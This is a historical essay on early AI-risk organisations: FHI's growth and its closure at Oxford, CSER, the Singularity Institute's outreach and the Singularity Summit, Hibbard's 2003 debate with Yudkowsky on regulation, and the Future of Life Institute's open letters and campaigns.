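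The fullest account of what followed is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg was one of FHI's first researchers. Less than two years before he started there, he had written a statement of support for the Singularity Institute's 2004 bulletin. He warned readers that his history would not be unbiased.

Martin's money came through the university's new James Martin 21st Century School and was meant to last three years. With extensions, it totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little under £200,000 a year. The Singularity Institute had been operating on much less. Sandberg thought it surprising that FHI had started at all, because academic funders look for prestige, a track record, a clear target and an established discipline, and FHI had none of these. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about foundations in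 2002.

For its first few years, FHI employed three researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Their first large project, which had European Union funding, was about the ethics of improving human abilities. In a comment that Sandberg reproduces, FHI explained that it had too little unrestricted money and had to "chase academic funding pots".

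Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, with another 32 papers in preparation. This total is high for four salaried people in 21 months, and it probably includes work by unpaid associates or work begun before the four arrived. A later count, for 2008 to 2010, was 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters.

Little of this early work was about AI. FHI's members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but it became a main subject only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. By then the Singularity Institute had been working on the problem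 for a decade with far less money.

The university also influenced whom FHI could hire. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Oxford set the pay scales. Sandberg wrote that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose home discipline was not philosophy. He also thought the preference for conventional academic careers had kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

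Bostrom protected his researchers from other university duties. They did not have to teach, and as FHI's funding became less restricted they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. It was "basically impossible" to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI gave them contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimated that FHI offered about 30% of these researchers an extension.

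After *Superintelligence* was published, FHI no longer struggled for money. In 2015 its researchers received $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times everything FHI had raised from the Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors between 2005 and 2016, and was at the time the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

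Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. They worked on AI safety, AI governance, biological risks and the ethics of future populations, and some of them advised the British parliament. FHI still belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, even though most of its researchers were not philosophers.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. FHI negotiated some exceptions, but researchers left when their contracts ran out, and it could rarely replace them. A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 Oxford closed the institute.

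FHI's staff described years of delay before this. They invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Some delays had more serious effects. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project that forecast the course of COVID-19, and in 2020 he wanted to extend it to the whole world to warn of a possible second wave. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

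FHI also antagonised people at the university over small things. The university criticised its staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, later wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

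The faculty and FHI disagreed more deeply about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, assistant director of FHI from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". When FHI had little money, it had to meet the faculty's standard as well as its own. The large unrestricted grants relieved much of this pressure, but the faculty still controlled hiring.

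Bostrom did little to maintain FHI's relationship with the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Sandberg also admitted that FHI had invested too little in university politics and had kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

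In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and his colleagues could not get answers about FHI's future because the university would discuss it only with him, as director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. The scandal damaged FHI's reputation, but it did not cause the hiring freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

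In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in its faculty at Oxford, and Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy". A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Another statement, quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, called it a "difficult decision". Both university statements praised FHI's contribution to its field, and neither gave a specific reason for the closure.

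Bostrom said that the university had told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him.

Most of the detail therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked there, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to be interviewed. Still, Sandberg and Ough report enough of FHI's own mistakes that it is hard to believe FHI was purely a victim of persecution. The Global Priorities Institute, another new centre studying large questions about the future, was still operating in the same faculty when FHI closed. Its work was closer to ordinary academic philosophy, so the faculty could probably judge it more easily.

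### The centre at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at the University of Cambridge in 2012 with help from FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh played a key part in setting it up and became its founding executive director. Sandberg called CSER and FHI "sibling institutes".

Two of CSER's three founders were already senior figures in British academia, with more standing than Bostrom had in 2005. An encyclopaedia article, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, names the founders as Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and the donor Jaan Tallinn. Price's and Rees's standing may have made the centre easier for Cambridge to accept, though it doesn't show why the centre lasted.

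CSER still exists at Cambridge in 2026, after 14 years. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, a larger Cambridge body, lists it as one of its three research centres, and the institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* page names Amadae as CSER's director.

CSER's posts look much like those in the rest of the university. The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* page, which may be out of date, lists research associates and an assistant professor of global risk and resilience. In an undated advertisement, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, CSER sought someone to study environmental problems related to catastrophic risk. The job would suit someone with a PhD in a technical field. CSER is a permanent centre for the wider subject, so a person concerned only with AI would have to share it with people who study climate and disease.

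### Is a university's name worth its rules?

People with an unfamiliar worry have trouble getting others to listen. Academics, officials and foundations can't investigate every strange claim, so they look for signs that someone competent has already done so. A university's name is one such sign, and the university also puts newcomers near people who can correct their mistakes. In return, it decides whom they may hire, what money they may accept and how quickly they can act. Joining a university is sensible if being listened to is worth more than the lost freedom.

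FHI does seem to have gained a hearing. Its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk brought scattered researchers together, and an AI conference it hosted in September 2013 drew academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Amlin paid £0.9 million for joint research on how errors in shared computer models could threaten the whole insurance business. Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. Some of this was due to Bostrom himself and the success of his book, and nobody can say how he would have done without Oxford. But Yudkowsky had been publishing on the same danger since 2001, and few academics had paid attention.

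By 2011 this had become a serious weakness for the Singularity Institute. When its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, invited questions online, one person wrote that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did. Another respondent, evidently someone close to the institute, named several academics who had found its work useful, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, but conceded that they were a minority, and that the institute had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with academia.

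The institute's legal form alone doesn't explain this, since a charity can hire people with PhDs and send papers to journals. Chalmers thought the institute had made a major advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and he was frustrated that it hadn't done more to explain the advance to specialists. Nobody had the power to insist that the institute publish this work.

At FHI, grant-makers and appointment panels insisted on academic papers. The researchers resented this pressure, but it helped to produce the papers that made FHI respectable. FHI's standing therefore came partly from these requirements, because outsiders trusted its work more when they knew that other academics had judged it. An independent institute can seek the same judgement, as MIRI did when it turned to technical papers after 2013, but it has to impose the discipline on itself.

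The trade-off of being inside a university also changes over time. In 2005 FHI had four salaried people and no reputation, so it gained a great deal from Oxford's name and lost little from slow hiring. By 2019 it had its own reputation, a grant of £13.3 million and plans to hire many more people. A freeze was now very damaging, and Oxford's name added less. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

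Allan Dafoe established FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and it grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which survived while the rest of FHI shrank.

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of these institutes, since both groups had the same origin and dealt with the same faculty. The comparison is still loose, because the governance team had a narrower subject and its own leader, and it left after years under Oxford's name. Its success is better evidence that a university can be a good place to start than that a new group can do without one.

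The rest of FHI considered leaving too. Its senior staff discussed independence, a move to one of Oxford's colleges and a transfer to the Faculty of Physics. They also thought of letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive handled the management. None of this happened, partly because they did not want to give up their connection with Oxford. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough gives no independent evidence for this.

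As an independent charity, the Singularity Institute had nobody who could freeze its hiring, but in 2002 one couple's money troubles nearly ended its research. A large, secure fund would have removed that danger, but FHI had one and still closed. The best protection for a charity is therefore to have several donors who don't depend on one another. A university centre also needs support in the faculty, and FHI's leaders realised this too late.

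Researchers could also get some of a university's standing without joining one. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Oxford University Press published in 2008. He also spoke at FHI's conference that year. He reached an academic audience while still working for a small Californian charity.

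## The awareness-raising body

An awareness-raising body succeeds when people come to believe or do something they otherwise would not have. This is harder to check than the quality of an institute's papers. Conference organisers can count attendees, but they seldom find out who acted differently afterwards, or who would have done so anyway.

What counts as success also depends on the audience. The general public can vote, write to politicians and make a new law popular, so a campaign aimed at them needs to win over many people. A campaign for donors and recruits may need only one or two people, as the Singularity Institute's long reliance on the Atkinses' money suggests. Scientists and officials can change research or the law directly, but they have reputations to protect and tend to avoid causes that look eccentric, so a thrilling talk about the end of death might put them off even if it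 attracts volunteers.

### Two early campaign groups

In June 2001 some Extropians announced the Progress Action Coalition, or "Pro-Act", to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against people they called neo-Luddites. They wanted the public to worry less about AI. Samantha Atkins (2001) replied on a mailing list that she had seen little more than a one-page website without links. She asked who was in charge and whether the coalition needed help.

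The Singularity Action Group had a website by 2003, but very little other evidence of it survives. Its name suggests that it wanted supporters to do something about the Singularity, but there is no membership list, budget or record of events to show how many people belonged or what the group asked of them. The best evidence of its message is a quotation on its front page from a Daniel G. Clemmensen, who promised that people would soon know everything that can be known and could achieve anything the laws of physics allow.

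That line survives because a physics enthusiast copied it into an online forum. In *Is the Singularity Action Group Too Optimistic About Future Possibilities?*, Adam found the group "a tad naive" and thought it had misunderstood the Singularity, which he took to mean being able to build almost anything, not knowing everything. Another user replied that the group was harmless because nothing it did would hasten or delay the Singularity, if there ever was one.

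The blogger Sellar came across the group's website in October 2003 and, in *Singularity Action Group*, called its members "slightly unhinged" but interesting. He doubted that the Singularity would come soon and thought the group underestimated both its risks and its benefits. He also thought that problems such as poverty and global warming were more pressing, and that leaving them unsolved would put people in a worse position if a Singularity did come.

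None of the three strangers seems to have been persuaded to join, though three is a tiny sample. The forum user who called the group harmless raised the hardest problem for this kind of organisation, which is that trying to change public opinion is pointless if it can't affect how AI turns out.

### Bill Hibbard's case for a public movement

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that public opinion would be decisive. On 9 May 2003 he sent the SL4 mailing list a response to the Singularity Institute's guidelines, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky had written in *Creating Friendly AI* that he expected any regulations passed by Congress to be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to make AI friendly. Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

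He first argues that only corporations and governments could afford the most powerful AIs, which would run on computers costing $5 billion, a million times the price of the $5,000 machine on a researcher's desk. These owners would decide what the AIs valued, and they would choose what they already valued themselves, which is profit for corporations and political and military power for governments.

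Hibbard expected the important ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to benefit everyone. But he did not think their good intentions would help much. The researchers would publish their ideas, sell them or already be working for a wealthy organisation. A government might also seize the work and forbid them to publish, as he said had happened with research on cryptography in the 1970s.

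Hibbard argued that only the law could force powerful organisations to protect everyone's interests, much as it stops them from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. An agency would have to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. Because the rich and powerful would resist, elected governments would act only if a strong public movement pushed them. Someone who accepts this argument has good reason to found an awareness-raising body, but little reason to found a small team that hopes to build a safe AI before anyone else.

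Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He thought Hibbard's politics depended on six assumptions:

- AI is a tool that amplifies its users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
- An AI's power is proportional to the computing behind it, and everyone has much the same theory.
- No AI suddenly improves itself far beyond the rest.
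- It is easy to give an AI whatever morality one likes.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Officials can understand the choices that matter, and conflicts over those choices matter more than the builders' competence.

Yudkowsky rejected all six. He could not write a set of rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written the rules themselves. He expected trouble explaining his method even to people eager to learn it, and saw no chance of enforcing it on people who opposed it.

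He also denied that there was any reason to fight over whose values to give an AI. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI particular values would also know how to give it values that represented all of humanity fairly. He found it hard to believe that a person with such a deep understanding of morality would use it for anything "so small and mean" as enriching a company. He thought that people who fought without that understanding were fighting over who got to commit suicide.

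The claim about character is the weakest part of the reply. Yudkowsky gave no evidence that people who understand morality well enough to build it into a machine will also act on it, and Hibbard had already warned against relying on individuals' good intentions. Yudkowsky's point about accidents is stronger. If nobody knows how to make an AI safe, a law requiring companies to do so will not help.

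However, a law can also order AI developers to stop. Officials can find a computer that costs billions of dollars without understanding Friendly AI. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power people might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. But in 2003 he also expected that someone with enough insight could build a seed AI with far less hardware, which would have made a ban hard to enforce. Since then, the cost of leading AI projects has moved much closer to Hibbard's forecast. By 2023, Yudkowsky was calling for a halt, and he too wanted governments to act on AI.

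The May 2003 exchange continued on SL4. Goertzel suggested that the two men mainly disagreed about how quickly the Singularity would develop. This seems right, since a slow change would give voters and officials time to act. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could not rapidly improve itself, he might treat disputes about it as ordinary politics. The Singularity Institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he did.

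Hibbard came away thinking that the institute's supporters despised ordinary people and democracy. They reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity. He did not start a movement of his own. Twenty years later he was still trying to interest the public, this time in making AI on the internet more transparent. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists an article on the subject that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected in 2023.

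### The institute's advocacy director

The Singularity Institute did not adopt Hibbard's plan for a political movement, but within a year it had begun to pay more attention to publicity. In April 2004 it appointed Michael Anissimov advocacy director, to represent it at conferences, approach other communities and write for a wider audience. Anissimov said that summer that technologists such as Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil had been informing the public about AI, but that more awareness was needed. He especially wanted more thoughtful people to join the discussion of AI ethics and strategy.

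The institute's first campaign under Emerson used the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, which was based on stories by Isaac Asimov and due in cinemas on 16 July 2004. In the stories, three laws forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves. The institute planned a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to explain why rules like these would not make a real AI moral, a problem that Asimov's stories often explored. In May, Emerson appealed for writers, designers and people who could raise the site in search results for the film.

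This was a sensible way to reach strangers, because the film would already have made them think about robots and the institute had one specific mistake to correct. But the organisers had only about two months and depended on volunteers. Emerson also asked supporters to spread the news in person, because the movement for a safe Singularity "advances by word of mouth".

Much of the institute's other publicity was about what AI could do for people. In its bulletin, the institute promised that greater intelligence would make it much easier to treat Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. Popular Science's *How Would Transhumanists Modify the Body?* (January 2005) listed the institute among transhumanist websites and gave its goal as "make humans smarter". This was a fair summary of the hopeful half of the institute's message, but it left out why the institute thought an AI might kill everyone.

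Fight Aging!'s *A Few Other Transhumanist Advocacy Non-Profits* described the institute as an organisation "focused on advocacy". The institute would have disagreed, since it regarded its planned AI as the centre of its work. But it had no AI to show outsiders, who could read its websites and hear its speakers.

The institute later also used free adverts from Google to bring people to web pages it had made about emerging technologies. *SI/MIRI's emerging tech summaries* records that this experiment "mostly failed" and that the pages would not appear on the institute's next website. People who click on a search advert have shown a brief interest in a technology, but they don't necessarily care about AI safety.

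### The Singularity Summit

Conferences worked better, at least in attracting well-known people. In September 2003, before Emerson joined the institute, *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003) advertised the Accelerating Change Conference, a three-day meeting at Stanford University, with a $50 discount for SL4 readers. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, and the Singularity Institute held it every year until 2012.

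Even then, some sympathetic observers thought the movement lacked an organisation for reaching outsiders. *Seminal singularity and AGI events*, a blog post from May 2006, complained that theory still dominated action after decades. It proposed regular workshops, a technology roadmap and a marketing, outreach and policy organisation modelled on the Foresight Institute. The Summit, an annual event, supplied some of the outreach but was not a policy organisation.

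| Year | Place | Listed speakers | Some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 14 | Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 20 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro |
| 2008 | San Jose | 17 | Vernor Vinge, Cynthia Breazeal, Justin Rattner |
| 2009 | New York | 24 | David Chalmers, Robin Hanson, Marcus Hutter |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 18 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
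| 2011 | New York | 25 | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Ken Jennings |
| 2012 | San Francisco | 20 | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Melanie Mitchell |

Kurzweil spoke at all seven. The other speakers did not all share his views. McKibben, an environmentalist, had written against technologies that would remake human beings. Brooks and Norvig were established figures in robotics and AI. The speakers in 2011 included Jennings, the quiz champion whom IBM's computer Watson had beaten on television that year, and David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project.

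Most of the speakers had little to do with AI safety. In 2010 Yudkowsky shared the programme with Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of parrots; Ellen Heber-Katz, who worked on regeneration in mammals; and Randi, a magician who exposed fraudulent psychics. The broad programme probably attracted people who would not have gone to a conference about dangerous AI, and it let respected scientists appear without endorsing the institute's views. But someone could attend the whole weekend and leave thinking that the Singularity was mainly about longer lives and better gadgets.

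The Summit also inspired three conferences in Melbourne, in 2010, 2011 and 2012. It helped the institute meet people with money or academic standing, whom it had rarely reached through its mailing lists. Tallinn and Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both spoke at the Summit in 2011 and were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It is impossible to know whether they would have worked together without the Summit. The Singularity Institute sold the Summit in December 2012.

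### Did publicity help the builders?

One objection to publicity is that it may speed up the development of dangerous AI. Speakers who warn about AI tell their audience that it could soon be enormously powerful and that it could go wrong. Ambitious listeners may believe the claim about power, discount the danger and start AI companies, and investors may fund them for the same reason. This would add to the AI development that worries campaigners and leave them less time to make AI safe.

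The 2010 Summit is the usual example. Hassabis and Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that year, are often said to have met Thiel through the event, and Thiel became one of their early investors. The story is plausible because Hassabis and Legg spoke there and Thiel had helped to start the Summit. But Thiel was not among that year's listed speakers, and the programme can't show whom the founders met or what they discussed.

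If the story is true, the Summit may have given Hassabis and Legg an investor, but not the idea of building a general AI, since the organisers had invited them to speak on that subject. An investor could matter a great deal to a new company with an unusual aim and nothing to sell, although Hassabis and Legg might have found the money elsewhere a few months later. Someone who thinks Thiel's support was hard to replace should count DeepMind as a serious downside of the Summit.

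The same contacts may also have made AI companies more willing to listen. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2018 DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all supported the institute's letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Their support shows that campaigners could still reach them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would slow down their main work because campaigners asked, since such a law would have required DeepMind to give up very little.

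### Did extreme claims discredit the cause?

Another objection is that people who hear alarming claims from strangers will dismiss both the claims and the subject, making it harder for later speakers, including careful ones, to get a hearing. The Singularity Action Group had this problem on a small scale, and around 2010 LessWrong users argued about whether the Singularity Institute was making the same mistake.

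One user wanted to drop the word "Singularity", though they thought it was cool, because people associated it with utopian stories about the future. The user was embarrassed by a Facebook group that encouraged members to walk up to strangers in the street and tell them about the Singularity, and thought this was practically a religion. They thought supporters should instead present the subject as a serious and difficult research problem. Another user doubted that the criticism was entirely right.

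*Altruist Support*, a LessWrong post about improving the institute's website, led to a similar argument. A commenter objected that there was no basis for claiming that "we all die" if Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, ever succeeded. He thought the community should discourage such attacks because unscrupulous organisations were the most likely to use them. The post's author had wanted the institute to fix its website, but changed his mind and volunteered to do it himself.

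Goertzel, an early supporter, was a more important loss. He had spoken at the Summit and been the institute's director of research. In October 2010 he publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that advanced AI built without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He still shared many of the institute's other beliefs and stayed on as an adviser, but he was building AI himself, and the warning had not persuaded him to wait for a proof.

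A potential donor on LessWrong instead wanted informed opinions from people outside the institute, and a clear summary of the evidence like those that already existed for climate change. Without one, he said, he would have to finish his basic education and then read the institute's sources before he could judge its claims, so he might as well not donate for the next five years.

Another user gave him one such opinion, saying that Robin Hanson thought there was about a 1% chance that an AI built by a very small group would rapidly improve itself and destroy the world. Hanson considered this high enough to justify precautions. Nearly seven billion people were alive in 2010, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 70 million expected deaths. Someone can therefore think the institute is almost certainly wrong and still want a few people to work on the problem.

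This suggests that campaigners could have made a more modest claim and still had a strong case. Yudkowsky believed that everyone would probably die, so he couldn't honestly put the danger at 1% for the sake of good publicity. But he could have put more of the argument in a form that a sceptic could check, as the donor was asking him to do.

The Lifeboat Foundation is a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It counts as an awareness-raising body because it mainly produces publicity, but it is a marginal case because it covers many dangers besides AI. Its blog has carried news of an effort to warn European policymakers about AI alongside promotion for a book on "quantum cosmology, computational physics and posthumanism". Readers of such a mix can easily lose track of which claims to take seriously, and those who distrust the book may well distrust the warning too. There is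 little sign that the foundation changed what AI researchers or governments did.

### The Future of Life Institute and the 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out to reach a much more respectable audience. Tegmark, Tallinn, Krakovna, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in March 2014. At its opening event at MIT, the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of technology. The panellists included the geneticist George Church and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek.

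FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 was called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Its stated goal was to find research that could help maximise the future benefits of AI. An AI researcher could support that goal without believing that AI research was about to cause a catastrophe. The institute circulated an open letter on AI safety at the conference, and many AI researchers later signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

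Musk's $10 million let FLI act on the letter straight away. In its first round of grants, FLI awarded $7 million to 37 projects, an average of about $189,000 each. About a quarter of the total went to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. FLI's own work was to build agreement that this research was worth doing. It paid other people to do the research, although it is sometimes described as a research institute.

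This worked very well with scientists, with little loss of credibility. Within a year of its founding, FLI had the support of many academics, few of whom had been won over by the Singularity Institute in more than a decade. But FLI also benefited from the attention given to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and from improvements in AI that made the worry seem less strange.

Raising awareness of AI risk could still attract people who would build AI. In December 2015 Musk helped to found OpenAI, which became one of the leading AI companies. He had been worried about AI before the Puerto Rico conference, so FLI did not cause this. But he responded to his worry both by funding safety research and by helping to start another laboratory, and the organisers of a campaign that alarms rich people cannot control which response those people choose.

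FLI kept working with the same kind of audience for several years. In 2017 it held a private conference at Asilomar in California, which produced principles for AI development. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the most influential researchers in the field. The principles may have influenced the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development later adopted. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, so it no longer had to depend on Musk or any other donor for its next campaign.

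### From scientists to the public

In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking AI companies to pause work on any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable and said governments should impose one if the companies did not agree. This would have required companies to stop developing their most valuable product, whereas in its 2015 letter FLI had asked researchers to study safety, which most of them could do without giving anything up.

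Bengio, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. The signatories had different views. Musk and some others feared human extinction, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more concerned about risks such as AI-generated propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company, signed even though he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. A vague agreement can attract many famous signatories, but it also makes it hard to know what each of them supports.

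Some experts thought the letter drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, said it treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". FLI had also been embarrassed in January, when a Swedish magazine reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right newspaper. Tegmark said FLI withdrew the offer after learning about the newspaper's views.

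Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and they did not pause. The publicity may have had more effect on politicians. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give a group of senators its views on regulation. Hibbard had made a similar argument for twenty years without an organisation behind him, and two newspapers turned down his article on AI transparency that year.

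FLI went further in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The signatories included the AI pioneer and Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll FLI released at the same time, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

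FLI had an interest in that result, and people can agree with a pollster's statement without caring much about it. FLI's next campaign, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, at least required people to sign their names. It called for the same prohibition, compulsory safety tests for consumer AI before release, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Its backers included the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers. More than a million people had signed by September 2026.

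This comes close to the broad public movement that Hibbard wanted in 2003 and goes far beyond anything the Singularity Institute attempted, though MIRI also turned to public campaigning in its later years. No government has adopted the prohibition. Signing a declaration takes little effort, so politicians will want to know how many of the million signatories would change their vote over the issue.

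FLI had its clearest influence on the law in the European Union. While the EU was preparing its Artificial Intelligence Act, FLI successfully argued that the act should cover general systems such as GPT-4 as well as AI made for particular uses. Hibbard was right that campaigners could get rules for AI, but in this case they did so mostly by persuading a fairly small number of officials and legislators, without needing a million signatures.

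## What each form asked of its people

More than a million people could sign the Future of Life Institute's declaration of March 2026 because signing took a few minutes and left the rest of their lives unchanged. In 2012 the Singularity Institute wanted researchers who would turn down every later job offer, however good. Both organisations asked for commitment, meaning whatever people give up or promise to belong to a group or support it.

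A group can ask its people for belief, time, money, a career or secrecy, and some of these are harder to withdraw than others. A volunteer can stop turning up next week. Donors can stop giving, though they can't get their past gifts back. Researchers who spend ten years on unpublished work may have little to show another employer, and anyone who learns a dangerous secret has to keep it after leaving. Belief is unusual because people can't decide to be convinced when a group asks them to be.

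Five groups of supporters faced very different demands:

| | Belief | Time | Money | Career | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the Singularitarian list, 1999 | Dedication, unless rich | As much as they liked | Welcome | No demand | Keep posts semi-confidential |
| Singularity Institute volunteer or donor, 2004 | Agreement in principle | A weekly meeting for volunteers | From $10 a month for regular donors | No demand | No demand |
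| Member of the planned Friendly AI team, 2012 | Deep concern about AI risk | Full-time work | Refusing better-paid jobs | Lasting | Keep AI designs private |
| Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Interest in the research | Two or three years at first | Accepting university pay | Academic | Expected to publish |
| Signatory of an open letter | Broad agreement with the text | A few minutes | None | Some risk to reputation | None, since names are public |

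### Terms of entry to the Singularitarian list

People who wanted to join the Singularitarian list in 1999 had to register and then write to Yudkowsky. Applicants he didn't already know could send the first message they meant to post, or a link showing why he should be eager to have them. Those who sent neither had to describe themselves, including how long they had known about the Singularity, what skills or resources they would bring, and which known Singularitarians or Extropians could vouch for them.

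Yudkowsky planned to remove members who made private messages public, reasoned badly, wandered off the subject or could not spell. Members had to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its writer had marked it public, because they might want to discuss their incomes or a half-finished business idea.

He asked for very little work, though. Members didn't have to reply to messages, and he had no target for how many they posted. They could vote on a question so that someone could truthfully report what "Singularitarians think", but this took at least 80% support and the result bound nobody.

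The terms were also openly unequal. Yudkowsky wrote that they followed supply and demand, and that he would relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He kept the strictest standards for people who had no scarce resources and had not yet contributed. He hoped the enthusiasts would pick up some practical sense from the tycoons and pass on some of their dedication.

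It was sensible for a mailing list to accept lukewarm supporters, because a millionaire's money is just as useful when the donor isn't devoted to the cause. A secret AI team has to be more selective, since a lukewarm programmer who knows the design may take it elsewhere.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Nine months later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky set out what he expected of a Singularitarian. He treated four of the nine principles as part of the word's definition. A Singularitarian had to want the Singularity, act to bring it about, rely on technology instead of magic, and want it for everybody.

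The last of these did not require altruism. People could be "in it for the godhood" if they believed that everyone else could have godhood too. But people who would consider it a failure if someone else built a successful AI did not qualify. Yudkowsky also accepted people who expected the Singularity to be the Apocalypse of their religion, as long as they kept this belief out of the engineering and preferably mentioned it no more than once.

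The other five principles described common attitudes, such as hoping for endless life and being unwilling to suppress other people's technologies. A person could reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky wrote that the principles were not articles of faith and that he had no particular authority to define them.

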